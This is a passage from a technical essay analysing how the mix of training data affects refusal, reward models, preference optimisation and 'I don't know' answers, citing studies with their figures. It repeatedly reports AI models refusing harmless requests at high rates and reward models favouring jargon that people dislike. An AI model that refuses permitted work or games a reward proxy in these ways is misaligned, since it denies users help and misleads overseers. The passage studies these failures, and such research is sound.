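Training on jailbreaks alone did more damage, roughly halving *d*′. Adding the harmless lookalikes restored some or nearly all of the loss, but neither mixed model distinguished the two kinds of prompt better than Llama-3-8B had before any training. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B recovered less: its *d*′ fell from 1.9 to 1.0, then rose to 1.4 with either half. Whether contrast examples "sharpen the distinction" can therefore depend on which model is used for comparison.

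### Why lookalikes break the threshold formula

Elkan's theorem doesn't cover lookalikes, because they are not a random sample of harmless requests. A more general formula does. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, let the probability of keeping an example depend on its content as well as its class. *Conditional Density Estimation via Weighted Logistic Regressions* (2020) writes out the effect on the log-odds, which in the notation used above is

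$$\log\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{1-p_{\text{train}}(x)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{1-p_{\text{use}}(x)} + \log\frac{a(x,\text{harmful})}{a(x,\text{harmless})}$$

Here *a* is the probability that a request *x* of the given class ends up in the training data. If selection within each class is random, *a* doesn't depend on *x*, and the last term is the logarithm of *r*/*d*, the implied cost ratio. If the developer favors harmless requests with alarming words, the last term is smaller for requests with those words, so the implied cost ratio varies between requests.

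Suppose 100 of 10,000 real requests are harmful. The word "shoot" appears in 90 of the harmful requests and 110 of the harmless ones. One developer trains on all the harmful requests and a random 900 of the harmless ones, about 10 of which contain "shoot". A second developer uses the same set but replaces 90 of the harmless requests that don't contain "shoot" with 90 that do.

| | Real traffic | Random harmless examples | 90 lookalikes swapped in |
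|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful to harmless, with "shoot" | 90 to 110 | 90 to 10 | 90 to 100 |
| Harmful to harmless, without "shoot" | 10 to 9,790 | 10 to 890 | 10 to 800 |
| Harmful to harmless, overall | 100 to 9,900 | 100 to 900 | 100 to 900 |
| Implied cost ratio, with "shoot" | | 11 | 1.1 |
| Implied cost ratio, without "shoot" | | 11 | 12 |

Both training sets have one refusal for every nine answers, so the simple formula gives an implied cost ratio of 11 for both. But for requests about shooting, the swap lowers the implied ratio to 1.1.

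Now suppose the model can detect only whether a request contains "shoot". With the random examples, 90% of such requests in training are harmful, so the model refuses them all. After the swap, only 47% are harmful, so it answers them all, including the 90 harmful ones. The lookalikes have moved the threshold for requests with this word without helping the model tell harmful ones from harmless ones.

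A model may also be able to learn to detect whether the target is a person. With the random examples, learning this would correct only the 10 mistakes on harmless requests about shooting. After the swap, it would correct 90 mistakes and so reduce the training loss much more. The same 90 lookalikes can therefore move the threshold in one model and sharpen the distinction in another, depending on what each can learn.

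Fithian and Hastie's method scores the data with a rough preliminary model and deliberately favors examples whose class is surprising given their score, such as a harmless request that looks harmful. These examples carry the most information about where the boundary should be. The method then corrects the final model for this selection. Developers of refusal data also favor surprising examples when they collect lookalikes, but they don't correct for it. They could hardly do so, because they would need to know how likely each kind of request was to enter their dataset.

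If the model is too simple for the data, changing the class proportions can do more than shift the threshold, even when examples are selected at random within each class. In an example by Fithian and Hastie, changing the proportions reverses the estimated effect of eating oatmeal on disease risk, because it changes which group of people most influences the fit.

### One contrast example for every ten refusals

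An early experiment with chat models found that a small number of contrast examples helped. In 2024, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a general chat dataset, UltraChat, and about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot. They then added CoCoNot's roughly 1,000 contrast examples. The test had 1,000 requests in five categories that a model should decline, and 379 similar ones that it should answer.

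Adding the contrast examples cut refusals of the answerable requests from 31.8% to 18.2%, or from about 120 of the 379 to 69. Refusals in the five categories hardly changed. This comes close to a comparison at equal refusal of the requests that the model should decline, so most of the improvement must be a better curve. A higher threshold would have reduced both kinds of refusal. The simple formula also predicts little movement, since 1,000 more answers barely alter the proportions of a mix that already contains a large chat dataset. (The paper calls false refusals Type II errors. By the usual convention, with refusal as the positive outcome, they are Type I errors.)

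Jain and colleagues also ran their balanced experiment with about 2,000 questions about recent news, which the model should decline, and 2,000 about earlier news, which it should answer. Both sets are about news, so a model cannot separate them by topic and has to use the date.

The test for this experiment combined 200 human-checked questions about dated events with general-knowledge questions and requests from CoCoNot's other refusal categories. The CoCoNot requests were included to show whether a model that had learned to decline one kind of question would decline others. The researchers concluded from their work with contrast data that it matters for reducing false refusals and helps a model switch appropriately between refusing and answering. The two experiments don't show that 1:1 is a better ratio than 10:1, because they also differ in subject, data source and test.

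### Separating lookalikes before safety training

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses harmless lookalikes without teaching the model to answer them. The method starts from the fact that training on one prompt also changes the responses to others. When a model learns to refuse a harmful prompt *x*, the probability that it refuses another prompt *x*′ changes roughly in proportion to their similarity:

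$$\Delta P(\text{refuse}\mid x') \propto K(x',x)$$

*K* is large when the same adjustments to the model's parameters affect its responses to both prompts. The researchers measured it for small samples of harmful, harmless-looking and seemingly harmful prompts. *K* between harmful and seemingly harmful prompts stayed high throughout ordinary safety training. Learning to refuse a question about "terminating" disliked people can therefore make a model more likely to refuse one about eliminating jobs at a company.

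The remedy is an extra stage before safety training that adjusts the model's activations, the numbers that represent a prompt inside the network, at one of the middle layers. A contrastive loss pulls together the activations of two harmful prompts, or of two harmless lookalikes, and pushes apart those of a harmful prompt and a lookalike. The push is strongest for the pairs that are hardest to separate. The layers above stay frozen during this stage. Ordinary safety training follows, with 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 refusals.

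The paper's proof that pushing activations apart reduces *K* contains a mistake. It derives an upper limit on *K* and shows that this limit is at least as large as a measure of how similar the activations are, but then treats the limit as no larger than that measure. The evidence for the mechanism is therefore empirical. *K* between harmful prompts and lookalikes was substantially lower after the extra stage, but those lookalikes came from XSTest, which also supplied all 250 lookalikes used in training.

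The researchers tested four ratios of harmful prompts to lookalikes on Qwen2.5-1.5B by keeping the same 250 lookalikes and varying the number of harmful prompts. The table shows how many prompts from five sets of lookalikes the finished model answered, and how often its responses to harmful prompts were safe.

| Harmful prompts to lookalikes | Harmful prompts | XSTest | CoCoNot | OR-Bench | OKTest | PHTest | Safe responses |
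|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra stage | 0 | 73% | 88% | 72% | 75% | 75% | 72% |
| 1:1 | 250 | 85% | 93% | 76% | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| 2:1 | 500 | 98% | 98% | 93% or 83% | 86% | 86% | 81% |
| 3:1 | 750 | 96% | 96% | 80% | 84% | 84% | 80% |
| 5:1 | 1,250 | 92% | 95% | 79% | 80% | 82% | 79% |

With any of these ratios, the extra stage raised both compliance with harmless prompts and the share of safe responses to harmful ones, so it improved the trade-off curve, at least for this model. In the two larger models, the stage greatly reduced false refusals but lowered the share of safe responses by only one or two points. Some scores on general knowledge tests also fell.

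The case for a particular ratio is weaker. XSTest shows the largest differences, but the extra stage had already used the same prompts. For OR-Bench, the ratio test lists 93% at 2:1, while the main results list 83% for what appears to be the same model. The lower figure is more plausible, because two other methods of judging the responses both gave 80%. Using 83%, average compliance on the four tests other than XSTest is 83.5% at 1:1, 88% at 2:1, 86% at 3:1 and 84% at 5:1. These are modest differences between single results.

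The total amount of data also grew with the ratio, from 500 prompts to 1,500. But longer training probably doesn't explain why 2:1 did better than 1:1. In a separate test, one pass through the 750 prompts of the 2:1 mix gave 90% compliance on XSTest, more than the 1:1 mix reached with what were probably three passes through 500 prompts. A greater variety of harmful prompts may have helped, as the researchers suggest. They attribute the decline at 5:1 to harmful prompts dominating the loss, which is harder to reconcile with their sampler, since it balances the two kinds of prompts within each batch.

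None of these ratios implies a cost ratio, because the contrastive loss uses only information about which prompts belong together, not whether to refuse them. The proportions affect how the model represents prompts, and the later training on refusals sets the threshold. This fits the results, in which the share of safe responses stayed between 79% and 81% while compliance on XSTest varied by 13 points.

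The researchers also added the XSTest lookalikes, paired with answers, to the safety training as ordinary contrast examples. Compliance on XSTest rose only from 73% to 75%, so the model still refused a quarter of the prompts it had been trained to answer. The 250 lookalikes may have had too little weight among about 21,000 other examples.

### Which contrast examples teach the most?

Training on ordinary harmless prompts does little to stop a model from refusing harmless prompts that look harmful. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, a control model trained only on plain harmless prompts refused 32% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 22% before training. The researchers argue that plain prompts don't look like jailbreaks, so they cannot teach a model to separate the look of a jailbreak from a request for harm.

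In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) made contrast examples from the harmful prompts in the training data. They asked GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from each prompt and keep everything else. A request for the steps to break into an office filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to access the cabinet legally and securely. They call what remains a *refusal trigger*, because training on the harmful version can teach a model to refuse the harmless version too.

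To test this, they rewrote the triggers at three levels of decreasing similarity and trained a Llama 3 model with its safety training removed. With refusals weighted at 0.2 and ordinary answers at 0.8 during training, the model refused 71% of the original triggers, 64% at the second level and 45% at the third. Before training, it had refused less than 4% of each. Training therefore made the model refuse harmless prompts more often the more closely they resembled harmful ones.

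The researchers then replaced the harmless part of the training data, about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, with 248 triggers paired with helpful answers.

| Test of the Llama 3 model | Before training | With Alpaca | With 248 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, ordinary user requests (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Refusals, school mathematics problems | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Refusals, difficult lookalikes (OR-Bench) | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
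| Harmful prompts answered (SorryBench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The model trained with Alpaca is a strange baseline for measuring the triggers' apparently enormous advantage. It refused nearly every mathematics problem, although it had trained on thousands of answered instructions. Bianchi and colleagues mixed a similar amount of Alpaca data with up to 2,000 safety examples and saw nothing like this. The refusals in the newer experiment's training data may have had far more weight than their number suggests.

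Comparing triggers with their rewritten versions is more informative. With the second-level versions as contrast examples, the model refused 55% of ordinary user requests and answered 3.5% of harmful prompts. With the original triggers, it refused 21% and answered 8%. Under the bell-curve assumption, raising the second-level model's threshold until it also answered 8% of harmful prompts would have cut its refusals of ordinary requests to about 38%. The original triggers, which are closer matches to harmful prompts, therefore seem to have raised the threshold and sharpened the distinction in roughly equal measure.

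Another way to find informative examples is to keep the harmless prompts that existing models refuse. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to write prompts that sound dangerous and another to judge whether they were. It kept a prompt only if at least one of four chat models refused it and a final check found it harmless. Eight models refused an average of 41% of the prompts in the resulting test, compared with 12% for XSTest and 6% for OR-Bench.

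Like the preliminary model in Fithian and Hastie's method, the selection favors examples whose class is surprising. Choosing the hardest positive examples had a less clear benefit in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. Mixed training on the hardest jailbreaks led to fewer harmful answers but more false refusals than training on random ones. For Llama-3-8B, *d*′ was lower with the hardest jailbreaks (1.7 versus 1.9), and for the 3-billion-parameter model it was the same to one decimal place. The choice of jailbreaks seems to have moved the threshold without sharpening the distinction.

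Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained several models on 12,000 general examples and 1,300 from FalseReject. For Llama-3-8B with general data from Tulu 3, the share of useful responses rose from 57% to 99% on their new test and from 45% to 65% on difficult OR-Bench prompts. Scores on four safety tests stayed the same or rose slightly. By the usual standard, this clearly improves the trade-off curve.

FalseReject's scoring makes it less clear whether such examples move the threshold or sharpen the distinction. Its answers explain the safe reading of a request, help with that, and warn about the unsafe reading. FalseReject counts such a cautious partial answer as a success whether the prompt is harmless or harmful, so a model that responded this way to every sensitive prompt would score 100% on both kinds without distinguishing them. Kim and Kim, in contrast, counted evasive half-answers to harmless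 prompts as refusals. Partial answers may still be what users need when a request is ambiguous, but a curve that covers only refusing or answering cannot represent them.

The content of the answers can reverse the effect that the threshold formula predicts. When Llama-3-8B was trained only on general reasoning problems, it responded safely to 17% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a standard safety test. When it was instead trained on a mix that included FalseReject's harmless prompts and reasoned answers, it responded safely to 100%. The added data contained no outright refusals, so if we had counted it as negative examples, we would have predicted a less cautious model.

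Lookalikes also need correct labels, and which label is correct can be a matter of opinion. People checked FalseReject's test prompts, but language models decided which training prompts were safe, under instructions to lean toward "safe" in ambiguous cases. One prompt given as an example of a good lookalike asks for the most lethal pressure points on the human body. A developer who adds many such examples with helpful answers makes the policy more permissive, even if the model also becomes better at following it.

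## What do the proportions of preference data do to a reward model?

The proportions of preference data hardly affect what a reward model learns if it can score responses to each kind of prompt separately. But if it treats different prompts alike, the proportions determine how much it rewards refusing in general, and later training can turn a modest reward for refusing into a very large change in behavior.

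A reward model is a network that scores responses to a prompt. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has picked the better one, and then train a chat model to produce responses that score highly. Each pair has one preferred and one rejected response, so the two kinds are always equal in number. But developers can vary how often a refusal is preferred to an answer, which depends largely on how many of the prompts are harmful.

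### From preferences to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them two at a time. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the version for language models:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers response *A* to response *B* for prompt *x*, and *r* is the reward. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If *A*'s reward is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39, the probability is 80%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 points to both doesn't change it.

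Suppose raters compare refusing with answering many times for a single prompt, and refusing wins a share *q* of the comparisons. The difference in reward that best fits these choices is ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). With ten times as many comparisons, the prompt would have ten times the weight in the loss, but the best-fitting difference would stay the same. A model that could fit every prompt separately would therefore learn the same rewards from any mix of prompts, as long as it saw enough comparisons for each. This developer changes only how often each prompt appears, so Elkan's theorem does not apply, because it concerns changing how often each label appears.

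In practice, a reward model rarely trains on the same prompt many times. It has to score responses to new prompts using features those prompts share with old ones, which is why the proportions of preference data matter.

### A model that notices only refusals

If every pair compares a refusal with an answer, and the reward model can detect only whether a response refuses, then it learns a single number, the bonus for refusing. If raters prefer the refusal in 95% of pairs with a harmful prompt and 5% of pairs with a harmless one, and five-sixths of the pairs have harmful prompts, then refusals win 80% of all pairs and the bonus is ln 4.

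The next stage trains the chat model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for departing from the model it started as. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the known solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π<sub>ref</sub> is the starting model and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. *Z* cancels when we compare refusing with answering, so training multiplies the odds of refusal by *e*<sup>bonus/β</sup>. With a bonus of ln 4 and a β of 0.5, the multiplier is 4², or 16.

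| Pairs with harmful prompts | Refusals win | Bonus for refusing | Effect on the odds of refusal (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 6 | 80% | 1.39 | multiplied by 16 |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 0 | none |
| 1 in 6 | 20% | −1.39 | divided by 16 |

A chat model that initially refused 5% of harmless requests would refuse 46% after training with the first mix. With a β of 0.1, the multiplier on the odds of refusal would be 4¹⁰, or about a million, though real training may stop long before it reaches this solution. The training odds are raised to the power 1/β here, whereas in a classifier they shift the model's odds only once, so working out an implied cost ratio from the preference data also requires knowing the penalty.

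The size of the bonus also has little to do with how much harm a refusal prevents. If 99% of raters prefer refusing to write a cruel joke, the bonus is 4.6. If 80% prefer refusing a question about a dangerous chemical, the bonus is 1.39, even if answering it could do far more damage. Bradley-Terry rewards measure how consistently raters prefer one response to another, so careless labeling shrinks the bonus.

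### Adding harmfulness

Suppose the reward model can also detect whether a prompt is harmful. This feature is useless alone, because both responses answer the same prompt and its effect cancels when their rewards are subtracted. The model needs a separate bonus for refusing when the prompt is harmful. It can then learn a bonus of ln 19, or 2.94, for refusing harmful prompts and a penalty of the same size for refusing harmless ones. With a β of 0.5, training multiplies the odds of refusal by 361 for harmful prompts and divides them by 361 for harmless ones. These values are the same for any mix that contains enough prompts of both kinds.

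If the model detects harmfulness poorly, the mix of prompts matters again, and lookalikes move the threshold as they do in refusal training. Suppose the model detects only whether a prompt contains the word "shoot", and the data has 90 harmful and 10 harmless prompts that contain it. Refusals win 86% of those pairs, and training multiplies the odds of refusing such requests by about 38. Adding 90 harmless lookalikes lowers the win rate to 48% and the multiplier to 0.83.

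### How Anthropic mixed helpfulness and harmlessness

An early experiment with chat models showed much the same pattern. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons at the AI company Anthropic. For the first, crowdworkers asked a model for help with a task and chose the more helpful of two responses. For the second, they tried to provoke harmful responses (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful of the two. The developers treated the other response as preferred.

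| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several responses, chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained on the feedback, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

The ratio of helpfulness to red-teaming comparisons rose from about 1:1 to 2.7:1 because the later stages added almost no red-teaming data. Most experiments used the first two sets, with a ratio of 2.2:1.

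Reward models trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other. A model that had learned nothing about helpfulness would be right about half the time. To do worse, a model must apply something it learned from the red-teaming data that is wrong for ordinary requests, such as a general bonus for refusing. The one-feature model, if trained only on harmful prompts, would likewise always favor the refusal and be wrong about 95% of harmless pairs.

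Training on both sets largely solved the problem. Bai and colleagues tested reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and found that larger ones judged both qualities better and were much less sensitive to the proportions. This would make sense if larger models are better at learning when to refuse. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper from the same company, also reports that a chat model trained on both kinds of feedback was significantly more harmless than one trained only for helpfulness.

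Several choices besides the ratio affected what these reward models learned. Crowdworkers could rate how strongly they preferred a response, but the developers used these ratings only to drop the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. A comparison about planning a bank robbery therefore counted no more than one about a rude remark. Crowdworkers and Anthropic's own researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, and such disagreement tends to shrink the differences in reward between responses. Reward models trained on the mixture were slightly underconfident, while those trained on helpfulness alone were well calibrated.

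The response a crowdworker chose became part of the conversation, so conversations in the helpfulness set tended to improve and those in the red-teaming set tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues thought this difference made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to continue conversations with the better response.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, analyze the public version of this dataset and report that about 72% to 73% of both preferred and rejected responses were refusals. They conclude that refusing has little effect on preferences, but equal rates would also result if refusals usually won on harmful prompts and usually lost on harmless ones. The refusal rate also looks implausibly high, given that nearly three-quarters of the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected were about helpfulness. Oprea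 and Bâra don't explain how they identified refusals. A more useful proportion would be how often refusals beat answers, calculated separately for harmful and harmless prompts.

### Do reward models exaggerate imbalances?

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) calculated this kind of statistic for features of style. It examined 2,500 pairs from a public dataset used to train four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. When only one response in a pair was formatted as a list or similar structure, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time.

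They then tested the reward models on pairs in which a language model had rewritten a response to strengthen one feature and keep the rest the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. On the jargon pairs, the reward models disagreed with the majority of raters more than half the time. Across five features, the presence of the feature correlated on average +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

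The researchers conclude that reward models turn slight imbalances in their data into exaggerated preferences. That is plausible, but their test can't measure the exaggeration because it records only which response scores higher. A win rate of 54.4% implies a jargon bonus of 0.18, and a reward model with exactly that bonus will score the response with jargon higher every time if the two responses are otherwise identical.

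The opposite signs of the two correlations are better evidence of a fault. On average, the reward models rewarded features that people slightly disliked once other differences were removed. In the training data, jargon may have appeared alongside qualities that raters wanted, such as expertise, and the reward models may have learned to reward the jargon itself. Rewarding structure was less of a problem, since people also liked structured responses in the matched pairs.

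Even a small, accurate bonus can have a large effect on the chat model. With a β of 0.1, the formula for the chat model implies that a bonus of 0.18 multiplies the odds of using jargon by about 6. The bonus implied by the 65.5% win rate for structure would multiply the odds of a structured response by about 600.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs where neither response had the feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one, and trained on the resulting pairs as well. Average disagreement with human raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The improvement was largest for vagueness and jargon. For structure, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, since the models' preference for it had already been close to people's and the new pairs lowered it too much.

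In these added pairs, the preferred response was already better for some other reason, so a reward model could fit the preference without learning to score jargon lower. A strict contrast pair would isolate the feature by matching a response with a copy that differs only in its jargon, although the developer would still have to decide how often the plain version should win.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) controlled the imbalance directly in an earlier experiment, reported in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*. They used mathematics problems with a correct preferred answer and an incorrect rejected one. In a chosen share of the training pairs, they gave correct answers one style and incorrect answers another, or padded the correct answers with repetition. They then tested the models on pairs with the opposite bias.

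A language model trained to write out its reasons before choosing resisted the bias better than an ordinary reward model. Once more than 20% of the pairs had the style bias, or more than 33% had the padding, the language model did significantly worse on the reversed pairs without the reasons. The same imbalance can therefore have different effects depending on how the model reaches its judgment.

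### Learning from single responses

Some feedback doesn't come in pairs. A user may simply click "thumbs up" or "thumbs down". Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, to train a chat model directly on such labels. The name refers to two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. For each example, training tries to increase this value:

$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the response is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if the response is bad}\end{cases}$$

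Here *r* is the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become since the start of training, and *z*₀ is a baseline for the model's overall change. The weights λ<sub>D</sub> and λ<sub>U</sub> set how heavily good and bad examples count.

To see what the weights do, take one kind of response that raters call good in a share *g* of cases. Its average value is

$$\lambda_U(1-g) + \big[\lambda_D\,g - \lambda_U(1-g)\big]\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big)$$

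Training treats *z*₀ as a constant, so it pushes this kind of response up if the bracket is positive and down if it is negative. The bracket is positive when

$$g > \frac{1}{1+\lambda_D/\lambda_U}$$

This has the same form as the threshold that minimizes a classifier's expected loss, with the ratio of the weights in place of the ratio of the losses from false positives and false negatives. With equal weights, KTO encourages any response that raters call good more than half the time.

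Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that the total weight on good examples (λ<sub>D</sub> times their number) is 1 to 1.5 times the total weight on bad ones (λ<sub>U</sub> times their number). With one good example for every ten bad ones and a λ<sub>U</sub> of 1, λ<sub>D</sub> should be between 10 and 15. At the lower end of this range, the threshold equals the overall share of good examples, here about 9%, just as balanced training puts a classifier's threshold at the base rate. KTO then encourages any kind of response that is good more often than that.

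Whether that is sensible depends on why good examples are rare. In one experiment, the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples at random and set λ<sub>D</sub> to 13.33. The resulting Llama-7B model still outperformed one trained with a standard method on the full set of pairs. In this case, the weights mostly reversed an imbalance the researchers had created. If users really dislike ten responses for every one they like, the same weights would encourage many responses that users usually dislike.

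The recommended range comes from trial and error. With equal numbers of good and bad examples, one model scored 53.5% on school mathematics with equal weights, 47.0% with λ<sub>D</sub> halved, and 43.0% with it doubled. Raising λ<sub>D</sub> to 1.33, within the recommended range, lowered its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 45.4%. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving bad examples more total weight when avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic language.

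When training refusals, however, a needless refusal and a harmful answer are both bad responses, so raising λ<sub>U</sub> makes both count more. A developer who considers a harmful answer 50 times as bad as a needless refusal can't express this with KTO's two weights. The balance between the two errors also depends on how many examples of each the data contains, unless the developer weights them separately.

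Reweighting also cannot replace the information in missing examples. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) adapted KTO to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which generates text by gradually filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The researchers removed varying shares of the good or the bad examples from a dataset of about 13,500, each time reweighting the rest so that both classes had equal total weight. Another language model then compared the trained model's responses with the original's.

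Removing good examples reduced the trained model's win rate much more than removing bad ones, so the weighted ratio is not all that matters. This may be because a good example shows the model what to write, while a bad one rules out only one of many possible responses. Jindal and colleagues list a principled way to choose the weights as a task for future work.

### The same pairs, opposite effects

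The strongest evidence that the proportions of preference data don't determine a model's refusal rate comes from *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*. After training five models on mixes of refusals and helpful answers, the researchers gave them further training on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless pairs. They used direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains the chat model on pairs without a separate reward model:

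$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, where each response's reward is β times the change in its log-probability. The preferred response is *y<sub>w</sub>* and the rejected one is *y<sub>l</sub>*. In theory, DPO produces the same chat model as the two-stage method, so the toy calculation also applies to DPO.

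The two versions of the dataset each had 10,000 harmful pairs and 10,000 harmless pairs. In every harmful pair, a refusal beat a harmful answer. The harmless pairs ranked one helpful answer above another in the first version, and a helpful answer above a refusal in the second. Among pairs where only one response refuses, refusals therefore win 10,000 to 0 in the first version and tie 10,000 to 10,000 in the second. A model that learned only from whether a response refuses would learn to refuse everything from the first version and would not change its refusal rate with the second.

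The table gives false refusals first and refusals of harmful prompts second. The second version was not tested on Fanar in a comparable way.

| Model | Before DPO | Two helpful answers | Helpful answer over refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 16.5% / 92.3% | 17.3% / 88.0% | 16.3% / 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6% / 92.8% | 17.8% / 85.7% | 17.9% / 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6% / 92.4% | 14.7% / 90.3% | 13.8% / 89.4% |
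| Llama-3-8B | 22.0% / 92.8% | 28.3% / 94.5% | 31.3% / 96.2% |
| Fanar | 14.0% / 90.0% | 30.1% / 97.2% | |

The two versions had almost the same effect on ALLaM and the Qwen models. For Llama, the version with pairs that penalize refusing led to slightly more false refusals, the opposite of what the toy model predicts. One possible reason is that the harmless prompts were too ordinary. If a model already answers a request almost every time, training it not to refuse that request changes little and may not carry over to sensitive questions about news, medicine or law.

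The larger differences are between models. Both refusal rates rose in Llama and Fanar and fell in the Qwen models. The measure *d*′, which is how well a model separates harmful from harmless prompts, changed by less than 0.1 in Llama, Fanar and the larger Qwen model, so DPO mostly moved their refusal thresholds. In ALLaM and the smaller Qwen model, *d*′ fell by about 0.2.

Which direction is better depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad a miss is compared with a false refusal. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, the second version improves Llama only if a miss is more than about 270 times as bad as a false refusal, and it improves Qwen2.5-7B only if a miss is less than about 160 times as bad. A developer who considers a miss 200 times as bad would do better to leave both models as they were.

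Chance probably does not explain the opposite directions. The researchers ran the second version three times on each of the four models, with the data files in different orders, and each model's results agreed to within one percentage point. The first version was less stable; one Llama run refused 74.8% of harmless prompts. The earlier training mix also cannot explain the contrast between Llama and the Qwen models, because all three had trained on 95% helpful answers and 5% refusals.

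The study does not identify the cause. Refusals could become less common even though they were the preferred response in every harmful pair, because the DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the two responses. The loss can decrease while both become less probable, as long as the harmful answer's probability falls by a larger proportion. The lost probability goes to other responses, some of which may not be refusals. The models may also generalize differently. In Llama, learning to refuse harmful prompts may spread to harmless ones, while in the Qwen models the preference for helpful answers may spread to harmful prompts. Tracking the probabilities of refusals and answers separately during training would help distinguish these explanations.

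## Do the same ratios govern admitting ignorance, agreeing with users and calling tools?

Training a model on more examples of saying "I don't know", standing by its answer or declining to call a tool generally makes it do that more often, including when it shouldn't. But the proportions that worked best differ severalfold between experiments, and none of those experiments tested whether the threshold moves as far as Elkan's theorem predicts.

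In all three cases, as with refusal, the model is trained to hold back, and it can do so too much or too little.

| Trained behavior | Positive example | Contrast example | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting ignorance | A question the model can't answer, with "I don't know" | A similar question it can answer, with the answer | Declining a question it could have answered | Giving a wrong answer |
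| Standing by an answer | A user disputes a correct answer, and the model keeps it | A user corrects a wrong answer, and the model changes it | Rejecting a true correction | Giving in to a false one |
| Declining to call a tool | A request that no available tool fits | A request that one of the tools fits | Failing to use a suitable tool | Calling an unsuitable tool |

(Several of the papers on these behaviors use "positive" and "negative" the other way round.)

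### Which questions count as unknown?

People can decide which requests are harmful without testing the model, but they have to test it to find out which questions it can't answer. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) therefore began by asking a model every question in the training set. It then trained the model on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong.

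In this method, the model's error rate sets the ratio, so a model that gets 40% of the questions wrong trains on 40% "unsure" examples. If users ask similar questions, the training odds equal the deployment odds, and the method implicitly treats a wrong answer and needless doubt as equally bad (a penalty ratio of 1).

A variant of the method fixes the ratio at one to one by asking the model each question ten times and labeling the half with the least consistent answers "unsure". If the model knows 80% of the answers, many of the "unsure" questions will be ones it usually gets right. The variant therefore reaches its ratio by changing which questions count as unknown, rather than by resampling the data to include more or fewer unknown questions.

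In 10 of 12 comparisons, R-Tuning ranked right answers above wrong ones better than ordinary fine-tuning did. But *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) reports that models trained this way say "I don't know" very often, even to answerable questions. Faulty labels may be one reason, because the method can label a known question as unknown if the model gives the correct answer in an unexpected format.

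Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions, keeping the number of "I don't know" examples the same but changing which questions they belonged to. In one version, "I don't know" replaced the answers to questions that the original model usually got wrong. In another, it replaced the answers to randomly chosen questions. Although the ratio was the same, only the first model learned when to abstain, saying "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar. The second learned only how often to abstain, and did so at about the same rate however familiar the question was.

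Their explanation is that fine-tuning can't easily teach a model facts it has no basis for, but it can teach what kind of response goes with unfamiliar questions. They demonstrated this by fine-tuning a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D if the question was familiar, but were always B or C if it was unfamiliar. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model's predictions came to an even split between B and C. The share of "I don't know" answers among unfamiliar questions therefore matters more than their share of the whole dataset, much as adding general instructions hardly changes the odds of refusal for prompts containing "shoot".

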